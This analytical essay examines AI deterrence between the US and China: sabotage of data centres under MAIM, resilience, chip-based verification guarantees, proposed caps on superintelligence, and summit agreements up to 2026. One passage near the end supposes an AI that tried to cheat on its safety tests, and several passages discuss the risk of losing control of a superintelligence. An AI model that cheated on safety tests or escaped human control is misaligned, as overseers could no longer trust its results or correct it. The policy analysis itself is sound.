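Under MAD, a government that does not attack has no retaliation to fear, so it largely controls its own fate. MAIM gives it less control, because the risk of sabotage depends on what a rival believes about its research. Even a government that restrained itself completely could lose a data centre if a rival's analyst made a mistake.

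Waiting also becomes more dangerous, because a government that thinks its rival is weeks from a superintelligence may soon lose its chance to sabotage the project. This pressure to act early is closer to that created by bombers parked on open runways than by submarines at sea, though a mistake would cause far fewer deaths. MAIM replaces the threat of nuclear retaliation, which governments almost never have a reason to carry out, with the milder threat of sabotage, which they might carry out quite often.

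Hatz describes an earlier idea that is closer to MAD. In 2022 Baum and colleagues suggested that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Such a threat would protect the projects that MAIM is meant to leave exposed, so a country that made it credibly would make MAIM much harder for others to practise.

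### Leaving data centres exposed

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare their proposal to the ABM Treaty, in which the superpowers agreed not to shield their cities against missiles. They argue that AI rivals should likewise agree not to harden their data centres against attack. If one country began hardening its data centres, the others might strike before they lost the ability to stop its project. A buried data centre would help a country planning a bid for dominance, just as interceptors would help one planning to strike first, and outsiders could not tell such a plan from ordinary caution.

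But the ABM Treaty preserved each side's ability to retaliate, while an agreement not to harden data centres would preserve each side's ability to attack first. The Soviet Union could leave most of its cities undefended in 1972 and lose nothing unless a nuclear war began, but a country that left its data centres open to sabotage would be relying on its rival's good judgement every day.

Staying vulnerable would also mean giving up more than it did in 1972, when interceptors worked so badly that the superpowers lost little by limiting them. Computer security often works, and companies need it for other reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors, so companies would have to shut out criminals while staying open to a rival state's hackers. Delaney concludes that someone who prefers MAIM to a race should advise companies not to aim for the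 highest standard of cybersecurity. Security that stops criminals but not states might be possible, because states usually hack better. But AI is helping criminals catch up, and a state that can break in to sabotage a model can probably steal it as well.

Theft might not ruin the scheme. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that stealing a model is itself a way of maiming a project, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But the company that spent billions on the model would object, and would lobby its government for better security.

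The parallel works best for a ban on burying data centres, which would be easy to check because satellites can photograph the excavation, much as they photographed large radars. A ban on stronger passwords or software repairs would be nearly impossible to check. If a treaty covered only buildings, data centres would stay vulnerable to missiles, but less destructive sabotage, such as cyberattacks, would gradually stop working.

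The cost of escaping mutual vulnerability is also unclear. McNamara could show that adding enough warheads to defeat a defence cost roughly a seventh as much as the defence itself. Hendrycks and Khoja say that protecting AI projects from sabotage would be slow and expensive, and they are probably right for now, but they give no figures.

### The four conditions

Under MAIM, a country whose AI project was wrecked could usually wreck its rival's in return, because its hackers and missiles don't depend on the project it lost. But the harm would not be unacceptable in the nuclear sense, since losing a data centre kills few people and the owners can rebuild.

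Escape is expensive at present, though a government that expected to win permanent dominance might pay almost any price. Wildeford and Delaney describe another way to escape, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI project, harden the project, and hide its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreements.

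States cannot easily tell how capable their rivals' AI is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that even the available tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They add that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's hidden cyberattack had already compromised it.

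Nuclear rivals could tolerate mutual vulnerability partly because extra warheads added so little. MAIM differs most on this point, because it assumes that a little more progress in AI might bring total dominance. If that is true, states could gain enormously from building more, and fear of sabotage has to hold back a temptation that nuclear rivals did not have. If it is false, states have little reason to sabotage each other.

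### Would sabotage work, and would anyone dare?

Wildeford and Delaney think sabotage lacks most of what made nuclear retaliation certain, such as an unmistakable attack, a known attacker and weapons that would survive to strike back. Cyberattacks might fail, owners can rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere, and AI could help hackers imitate another country's methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism judges MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the danger has fully developed, or on knowing who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage can deter a government regardless of who would carry it out.

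MAIM does not depend on anyone's weapons surviving a first strike. Sabotage is also easier than a disarming nuclear strike, which fails if even a few launchers escape. Suppose a project needs three more months on all its computers and an attack destroys nine-tenths of them. The remaining tenth would need 30 months, which is enough time for a rival to catch up or negotiate. The owner would buy or borrow replacements, so the real delay would be shorter, but sabotage can work without destroying every computer.

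Their answer on attribution is weaker. Frequent burglaries can deter people from buying a house on a street even if nobody knows who the burglars are, and anonymous sabotage might deter a government in the same way. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want the ladder to "communicate rising discomfort", which requires the target to know who is responsible. If American officials thought a sabotaged training run was an accident, they would learn nothing about China's limits, and if they blamed Russia, they would draw the wrong conclusion about whose limits they had crossed.

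The harder objection is that a state may be too frightened to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply mainly that a government can start low on the escalation ladder and show its resolve gradually. But in the same essay they cite American hints of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks as proof that vague threats can deter. If those hints have helped protect the power grid, as they suggest, the same hints could protect American data centres from Chinese sabotage.

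### Seeing a superintelligence coming

AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, published both his reply and one of the criticisms it answers, Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Arnold argues that governments will often misjudge how close a rival is to superintelligence. Spies watch chips, computing power and data centres, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter as much and would leave little to see. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread over a dozen or more companies. Arnold adds that the spying MAIM requires looks just like industrial theft, so each side will fight it.

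Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies did on comparable ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

Even a fairly accurate spy agency could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 suspicious developments are real bids for dominance. An agency that catches 90% of the real bids and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless developments would raise 67 alarms, of which 49, almost three-quarters, would be false. It would also miss two real bids.

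Arnold also fears a spiral like that of Schelling's gunfighters, in which each side strikes early because the other may strike on suspicion. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they say the problem comes from building a superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and regular talks would reduce it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks governments would ignore each other's projects if nobody had proposed MAIM, but a weaker defense of MAIM as advice. Encouraging governments to prepare sabotage, and to treat some kinds of research as close to an act of war, probably makes them more willing to act on the 49 false alarms. The ladder would help a little, since a false alarm that leads only to more spying does little harm, but an agency that believed it had a few weeks left would be tempted to skip rungs.

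### Coercion, and nothing left to lose

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within weeks of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the pursuit of total dominance is what coerces everyone else.

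The reply is reasonable as a moral argument, but it assumes that both sides agree on who is seeking dominance. An American company training a new model would say that it was making a better product, and its government would probably call an attack on it aggression. Wildeford and Delaney note that the world now treats training AI as normal and legitimate, and striking data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. It would have, but the superpowers took 27 years after the first atomic bombs to sign the ABM Treaty, and an intelligence recursion might leave only months for norms to adapt.

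The more damaging criticism from Rehman and colleagues is about incentives. Deterrence works when giving in is better for a government than being struck. Under MAIM, a government loses its AI project whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue.

How strongly the threat of sabotage deters a state depends on what else the state would lose by being attacked or gain by stopping. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a state, and having no programme while its rival carries on is worth 0. If sabotage only destroys the programme, racing is better than stopping whenever there is any chance that the sabotage will fail. That could change if an attack also caused further losses, say 3 in wasted money and damage, or if the rival would stop as well, which could be worth 4 because the state would have less to fear.

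| Does the rival stop too? | Extra loss if sabotaged | How likely sabotage must be to succeed for stopping to be better |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | Certain |
| No | 3 | 77% or more |
| Yes | 0 | 60% or more |
| Yes | 3 | 46% or more |

Hendrycks and Khoja mostly make the argument in the second row. A state determined to race would have to spend heavily on hardening, which would leave less for research. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures against it. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent a superintelligence, because it slows attempts to build one and pushes states towards safer methods. Here they concede much of the RAND point, since slowing a rival is a more modest achievement than deterring one.

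The stronger answer is in the last two rows. If both countries are exposed and both hold back, neither has to fear the other, and a country that stops is better off than one that is struck. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own in return for an American slowdown. However, each government would have to trust or verify the other's restraint, so the threat alone would not be enough.

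### Red lines and speed

Abecassis applies a checklist for successful deterrence to MAIM and finds that MAIM's biggest weakness is the lack of a clear line that governments can monitor. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is too late, because those AIs might create a superintelligence before anyone noticed or could respond.

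It would also be hard to say when a country had crossed the line. AI systems take over research work gradually, and a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Even developers, who will know more than foreign spies, cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a model considerably more capable after its main training is over.

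Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. A government is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it does not know when to threaten. To get around this, it might have to threaten things other than dangerous AI projects, which is close to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact lines. No rival has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly what it would do in response. Similarly, Delaney points out that nobody has defined what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nothing would happen.

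The reply on ambiguity mostly succeeds. Vague threats do restrain people, at least when the act is plainly hostile, such as flying a fighter into another country's airspace. Training a better programming assistant is not plainly hostile, so a vague threat against it might either deter nothing or deter ordinary business. Rendall and colleagues argue that the early stages of AI speeding up its own development may already be visible, because coding agents have become so important in AI engineering. Companies reached this stage without taking any single step that a rival could have called a bid for dominance.

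The reply on speed is less convincing. If a recursion took six months and rivals climbed all five rungs of the ladder, they would have about five weeks for each, including the time to notice the recursion, agree on a response, and see whether the other side backed down. If it took two years, they would have nearly five months for each, and the ladder would make much more sense. The policy would work at one end of the "months to years" range and fail at the other, so relying on it means gambling on how fast AI improves.

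Hendrycks and Khoja say that better inspections could let states set earlier limits with more room for error. Abecassis also wants earlier limits, but on things that are easy to see, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. States would then have to give up much ordinary AI development along with the dangerous kind, a result *Superintelligence Strategy* was trying to avoid.

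### Sabotage as a habit

Several analyses suggest that sabotage could become routine without deterring anyone. In 2026 models for RAND, Root treated the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. He found that both countries do best economically if they cooperate, but that each has reason to sabotage the other whatever the other does. Under MAIM, sabotage is a threat that ideally nobody has to carry out, but in Root's basic game both sides carry it out and end up poorer.

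Abecassis saw much the same in tabletop exercises about superintelligence. Players commonly had the United States and China secretly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not seen a scenario in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development. He also notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. A few games and one old operation don't prove much, but they support the view that sabotage only delays AI projects, and it is hard to deter a government from racing by threatening delay.

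MAIM's defenders hope that fear of losing control of a superintelligence will also restrain states. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose that a superintelligence built in haste has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster in which every country loses 1,000. Each country's expected loss is 100 whether America or China builds it. A government convinced that its rival will go ahead can therefore ignore the disaster and compare only winning the race with losing it. A disaster ten times worse would not change this comparison, because it would add the same loss to both sides. Fear of nuclear retaliation works differently, because a government can usually avoid retaliation by not attacking.

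Tan's model ends the race with a penalty on whoever deploys an unsafe AI and a promise that the winner will share the prize. Sabotage is a kind of penalty, but the model requires one twice as large as the shared disaster, and losing a data centre is a far smaller loss. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAIM, because successful sabotage also takes away the prize. The result also depends on each government believing that the other will go ahead regardless, and MAIM is meant to change that belief.

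Delaney has estimated how likely MAIM is to happen. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect a superintelligence held only by the United States to leave China almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three.

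These are one researcher's guesses. Lowering each by ten points brings the result down to 15%, and raising each by ten brings it up to 39%. Still, the exercise shows how many things have to go right. Delaney gives reasons why each link might fail. Many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, China might expect to copy American advances quickly, and Americans might doubt a new threat because many of Beijing's "final warnings" came to nothing.

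### When projects become harder to hit

MAIM depends on large, visible and poorly guarded AI projects, and each of those features could change.

Training that needs less computing would make projects harder to find and sabotage less effective. In the earlier example, an attack destroyed nine-tenths of a project's computers and stretched three months of work to 30 months. If a better algorithm then cut the necessary computing tenfold, the remaining computers could finish in three months. DeepSeek's model showed how quickly spending can become a poor guide to ability, though it was not a superintelligence.

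Dispersed computing would have a similar effect. Wildeford and Delaney think developers may learn to train a model across many places, so that no single building matters very much. Arnold notes that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope AI-assisted inspections will help once this happens, but objects that deterrence shouldn't depend on tools that don't exist yet.

Better security at AI companies might be the most dangerous change for MAIM, although it is desirable for almost every other reason. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper by two of the three scholars who wrote the *Triple Risk* article, points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile strikes alone. A government that suspected a bid for dominance would then have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and doing nothing. AI that repairs software may make projects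 this secure, unless it helps hackers just as much.

The commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepted that all this would weaken MAIM. The commenter replied that states should work to stay vulnerable as the technology changes, by keeping their computing power in a few large places, declaring how much they have and where it is, and agreeing not to harden it. A state could also threaten to attack any large underground data centre while it was still under construction.

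That would be much closer to the ABM Treaty than threats of sabotage are. But it would require the United States and China to agree on limits, inspections and definitions, and the threats were supposed to make such agreement unnecessary, at least at first. Two of the RAND critics, Mazarr in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and Mueller in his work with Frelinger, have since asked how countries could maintain stability by restraining themselves or withstanding a rival's success, without threatening to destroy the rival's projects.

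## Ways to limit AI without a mutual threat, 2025 to 2026

A government might hold back on AI even if no rival threatened to punish it. It might be confident that it could cope with falling behind, have proof that its rival's AI did not endanger it, or fear what a superintelligence could do to everyone. All three ideas gained advocates in 2025 and 2026.

### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

Cold War planners said that a country with a secure second strike could "ride out" a nuclear attack, so it had no need to fire early in a crisis. In their 2026 RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be in a similar position with AGI. If it could cope with a Chinese breakthrough, its leaders would have less reason to rush their own programme or attack China's.

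They recommend two kinds of preparation. The first is to make the American AI industry hard to cripple, much as silos and submarines protected missiles in the Cold War. The second is to get better at countering whatever weapons a rival's AI makes possible, as McNamara countered the Moscow interceptors with decoys and extra warheads.

Mueller had already described the protective measures in his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. They include shooting down incoming weapons, hiding facilities, keeping spare capacity (some of it in allied countries) and ensuring that no single loss would stop everything. Hardening varies with the target. A data centre has to withstand missiles and software has to withstand hackers, while a researcher may need protection from assassins or bribes. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American industry already make it difficult to attack.

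He also admits that protection has drawbacks. A government pays for it up front, whether or not anyone attacks, and an attacker can look for any remaining weak point. Protection also deters poorly when attacks are cheap. Suppose a hacking operation costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of destroying $1 billion worth of a rival's work. On average it does $10 million of damage, so it is worth trying even though it will probably fail.

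An anonymous critique, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), describes two agencies that the Rideout paper proposes, one to watch for dangerous uses of AI abroad and one to speed up the American response. The critic doubts that the strategy would be "relatively low-cost", which is reasonable, since duplicate equipment and tight security are expensive and slow down research. The critic also finds it contradictory that Frelinger and Mueller think spies could not reliably tell when a rival was close to AGI, yet expect spies to notice dangerous uses of AI in time. This objection seems weaker, because satellites can see the factories and test flights that a new missile or drone needs, though it does apply to hacking tools, which need neither.

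The critic's best point is that riding out a very fast AI breakthrough might only postpone defeat. Nobody can test a country's defences against weapons that a superintelligence has yet to invent, whereas everyone understood the danger that submarines protected against. A nuclear power can still deter an invasion if some of its missiles would survive an attack. Keeping nuclear launchers hidden and their command links working, the oldest kind of resilience, may therefore be the most valuable.

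### Why a rival's resilience matters too

In the race game described earlier, a state that held back alone lost 10 if its rival's lead proved decisive, and a state that won outright gained 5. Suppose a resilient state would lose only 2, and beating a resilient rival would be worth only 3. These numbers are invented too. The table shows how sure a state must be of its rival's restraint before it accepts a limit.

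| Chance that a lead is decisive | Neither state is resilient | Only this state is resilient | Both states are resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| 20% | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| 30% | 98% | 94% | 70% |

A state's own resilience helps, but much less when a decisive lead is fairly likely, because the state is still tempted to win. Its rival's resilience weakens that temptation by reducing what the state would gain from winning. Similarly, each of Schelling's gunfighters was safer if the other could count on living long enough to shoot back.

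If the United States alone became resilient, Americans would be less afraid of losing and China would have less to gain by racing. But China would still be afraid of losing, and the United States would still be tempted to try to win. To reduce the fear and the temptation on both sides, American officials would have to welcome China's efforts to protect its AI and military networks, which few would find easy.

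### Is hardening a threat?

Advocates of MAIM give the opposite advice, that states should leave their data centres exposed. Both camps appeal to the Cold War, but MAIM's advocates see a hardened data centre as like a city protected by missile interceptors, while Frelinger and Mueller see it as closer to a missile in a silo.

Neither comparison fits very well. Unlike a missile in a silo, a data centre does not deter an attack, since a country that lost all its AI could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If a country is using the data centre to seek dominance, protecting it is more like protecting a weapon built for a first strike. If AI leads are temporary, the data centre is more like a factory, and hardening it should alarm nobody. So the two camps disagree mainly about how likely a decisive lead is, and a government that thinks one is likely will probably see a rival's hardening as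 a threat, whatever its purpose.

Mueller accepts that there is a conflict: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". He says leaving the American AI industry exposed would be difficult even if Washington wanted to, because it consists of many private companies with a lot of redundancy. He also thinks most protective measures give their owner little offensive power. That is true, but a rival will worry more about what the measures protect.

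Some ways of becoming more resilient do little to alarm rivals. Tracing cyberattacks to their source and protecting researchers from assassins threaten only those planning an attack. A huge data centre under a mountain is much harder to present as harmless. A government that wants to become resilient without alarming its rivals could start with measures like the first two and put off building such data centres.

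### Mazarr's mutual restraint

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. His strategy, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", combines this promise with better intelligence about Chinese AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. The two countries could also work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

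Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving unevenly. AI might become superhuman at programming years before it changes medicine or manufacturing, because people still have to test drugs and build factories. No single advance would then let one country dominate the other, and neither would have much reason to attack. He says most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a similar view, in which the contest is gradual and using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He admits this could change if a sudden breakthrough made one side fear defeat.

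That is also when a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep. Mazarr says promises alone would not be enough and sees them as a base for further confidence-building measures.

His plan could also restart the race. He wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, spies on both sides would learn less, and neither country could be sure that it was keeping up. Each might then aim for a small lead to be safe. Perhaps a country could declare how much computing power it has and keep secret only where it stores backup copies of its models, much as rivals can count submarines in port but not find them at sea.

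Countries also have a purely selfish reason to build resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents and misuse to become a normal part of life. A country that handled them well could end up ahead of one that built the best AI first, because long-run success depends on the gains from AI minus the damage. This gives a government reason to prepare regardless of what its rival does. Resilience does not itself limit AI, though it can make a limit safer to accept, and governments still need some other reason to want one.

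### Guarantees built into the chips

A government might accept a limit more readily if its rival could prove it was complying. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a small "guarantee processor" that could provide such proof. It would be sealed with an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case, where it would monitor the chip and issue statements that others could check, for example that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. The owner would not have to reveal its code or data.

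The device could also enforce rules. For example, it might block a chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. The rules could change only if all or most of the participating states approved. A government could leave the ABM Treaty with six months' notice, but a government that wanted to leave this agreement would still own chips that enforced the old rules. It would have to make new chips without the device, which would give the other states time to react.

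Aarne and Petrie describe two promises that a state might make with this technology. The first, a "sovereignty guarantee", is that its AI work will not threaten other countries' security, particularly their nuclear deterrents. They cite the old limits on missile defence as a precedent. The second, a "balance of power guarantee", is that it will not get too far ahead in AI. States could keep that promise by capping the size of their models, sharing their best ones or developing them together.

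A leading state would prefer the first promise because it could keep its lead, but compliance is very hard to prove. Unlike a ban on interceptors, which everyone can recognise, a ban on anything that might undermine a deterrent has to cover inventions nobody has thought of yet. Checking it would eventually mean monitoring a country's entire research effort. Aarne and Petrie think this may be more feasible than it sounds if AI running on monitored chips does most of the research, but they accept that it would be intrusive. A state that is behind also has good reason to refuse, because by the time a dangerous invention appeared, it might be too weak to object. It would do better to demand a balance of power while it still had some leverage.

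The second promise is easier to check but harder to make. Caps on computing power are fairly simple to verify, but better algorithms would let a country do more and more with the same amount. Another version would let each side switch off much of the other's computing power. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less explosive form of MAIM, and it would bring back a milder mutual threat.

### What engineers and inspectors would have to build

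The first requirement is a device that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips are good enough, and a suspicious government might fear that a rival had planted a hidden weakness in the design. The two sides could design the device together, or each could supply its own guarantee processor. In the second case, every chip would carry both processors and shut down if they disagreed, so a weakness planted in one would be of little use without a matching one in the other. The two sides would still need a physical enclosure that both trusted.

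Inspectors would then have to watch the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and find the powerful chips that companies bought before the devices existed. Aarne and Petrie think ordinary gaming chips could be exempt. They also expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for secret data centres.

They suggest taking apart and examining about one device in every 1,000. If a cheat slipped 1,000 sabotaged devices into the supply, this would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. The chance would be over 99% for 5,000 sabotaged devices and less than 10% for 100. Sampling would therefore work well against a large secret training project, which needs many chips. It would do little to prevent the theft of a finished model, for which a single sabotaged device might be enough, so the other safeguards would matter more there.

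### How much proof is enough

Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

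Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. This would give each government warning without capping anything. It could appeal to both if neither was sure that a lead would last. But Daley writes, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". A government that expected to win permanently would refuse, because warning would help its rival catch up.

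He also thinks that solving one verification problem can make another worse. AI might help inspectors find cheating in a data centre's records, but it could also extract more commercial and military secrets from them. The inspected country would then want to hand over less, which would leave more doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand more access. Chips that reveal only whether their owner has complied are meant to prevent this cycle. They might, but people would probably then argue about whether the chips could be trusted.

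Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Mueller, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors who examined a country's AI might learn about almost everything, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the country's tanks and aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to recognise, for example by running it on distinct hardware. American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets offer some precedent. They started out with similar launch arrangements, but by the 1970s the missiles were in remote underground silos while the space rockets still launched from above ground. Such distinctions would help with rules about weapons but would not show whether a civilian model could also hunt for submarines.

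In their essay *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn AI researchers against confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. In one, international inspectors check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In the other, used in arms control, rival governments judge whether each is keeping to an agreement. They think the main obstacles to both have been political, and that planning around the worst case makes good verification harder. This fits the 1963 talks, where better instruments would have narrowed the disagreement but someone would still have had to accept some doubt.

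For a bargain to hold, verification has to reveal serious cheating early enough for the other side to respond, as satellites could with a nationwide missile defence. Suppose a secret training run takes six months and inspectors have a 50% chance of discovering it each month. They are about 98% likely to find it before it ends. But if the other side needs four months to respond, inspectors have to find it in the first two months, and they have a 75% chance of doing so. If the other side were resilient enough to need only one month, the chance of finding it in time would be about 97%. Resilience can therefore partly make up for imperfect inspections.

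### A ceiling on superintelligence

In late 2026 some AI company leaders began to argue for limits because of a danger to everyone, including whoever builds the AI. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reported in October that limits on how smart models may become were widely discussed at an annual AI conference in Berkeley. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that the leading labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability.

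*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes a proposed ceiling on AI capabilities that would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding even if its designers had given it the right goals. They say they would rather never build a superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

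This argument is attractive because it applies even when rivals cannot harm each other. A country with no advanced AI could suffer if someone else lost control of a superintelligence. The leading country also has a reason to hold back, since it would be among the victims.

Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, its initial training. A perplexity of two means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options, so lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the logarithm of OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, which means perplexity fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1. Labs would not pass the first limit until they could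 monitor their AI's behaviour well enough.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised two objections. Companies' perplexity scores are not comparable, because each company tests its models on its own private code. Perplexity also does not reflect the reinforcement learning that companies use after pretraining, which rewards a model for good answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own index of ability. Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

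Governments could fix the first problem with a common secret test, perhaps run on chips with the devices that Aarne and Petrie describe. The second is harder to fix because, although those devices might also measure how much reinforcement learning a company had done, a new training method could then fall outside both caps. The ABM Treaty dealt with a similar problem by defining a missile defence by its purpose, but it is much harder to define when an AI is too intelligent than when a system is able to stop a missile.

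The proposal also came from companies. Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier, while Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the labs. An agreement among American companies would not show Beijing what the American government was doing. A ceiling restricts the leader first, so Chinese companies, whose best downloadable models are some months behind, would have little to lose at first. That might make a ceiling easier for China to accept and harder for Washington.

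### When rivals disagree about the danger

Suppose two governments both value building a superintelligence first at 20 and losing control of it at -200. One thinks the chance of losing control is 5%, so it expects to lose 10 and gain nearly 20, and it goes ahead. The other puts the chance at 15%, so it expects to lose 30, and it stops. Only the second government wants a limit, because it estimates the same danger to be more likely.

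If Soviet leaders thought that Washington underestimated their ability to retaliate, they could test a missile or send more submarines to sea. But a government that thinks its rival underestimates the risk of losing control of AI can only argue, and the rival may suspect that the government is arguing because it is behind in AI.

Each government may also think that its own engineers are more careful than the other's. Suppose American officials put the risk of catastrophe at 3% if the United States builds a superintelligence and 15% if China does, and Chinese officials believe the reverse. Each side then expects to lose five times as much if the other builds one. If both think that somebody will build one soon, each has a reason to race even if winning brings no other benefit, and greater fear of the technology would strengthen that reason. Fear of nuclear retaliation does not create a similar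 reason to attack, because an attacker cannot avoid retaliation by being more careful.

A shared danger has led to limits before. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which spread radioactive fallout across borders. Scientists could measure the fallout, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that it was dangerous. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away, and both gave up fairly little because they could go on testing underground. A limit on the most powerful AI would require governments to give up much more, over a danger that nobody can yet measure.

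Rivals may find it easier to agree to limit dangers from outsiders. In Root's models, shared risks favour cooperation on keeping dangerous AI from spreading. Fearon thinks the leading AI powers might share an interest in stopping people from making biological weapons with AI, as the superpowers did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Such cooperation would not limit the AI race between the powers themselves.

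Better evidence might bring governments' estimates of the larger danger closer together. Aarne and Petrie point out that if one country reported that its AI had tried to cheat on its safety tests, others might think the country was trying to frighten them into slowing down. Chips that kept a record others could check would make the report easier to believe. Only the data centres where companies train and test their most advanced models would need these chips, and no government would have to accept a cap first. But the country with the alarming record would still have to be willing to share it with a rival.

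## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

The leaders of the United States and China, the top two AI powers, have discussed AI at five summits since 2023. So far neither country has agreed to limit how capable its AI becomes.

| When and where | What the two sides agreed | Does it limit a capability? | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, California | To hold official talks on AI | No | Only whether the talks happen |
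| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | No, but it limits how each side uses AI | No |
| May 2026, Beijing | To start a new dialogue on AI | No | Only whether the talks happen |
| September 2026, Washington | To set up the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | No | Only whether the other side uses them |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | By the American account, humans should be involved in major military actions | No, but it limits how each side uses AI | No |

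### Geneva and Lima

The two countries held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the results as modest.

One reason is that the two governments sent different kinds of people. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans were mostly technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Those officials might have had to consult colleagues at home to answer a technical question, such as how Chinese engineers test a model before the army uses it.

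The two sides also wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likens Beijing's approach to the one it took in earlier climate talks with Washington, which were partly meant to steady the whole relationship. The Americans saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing AI's risks.

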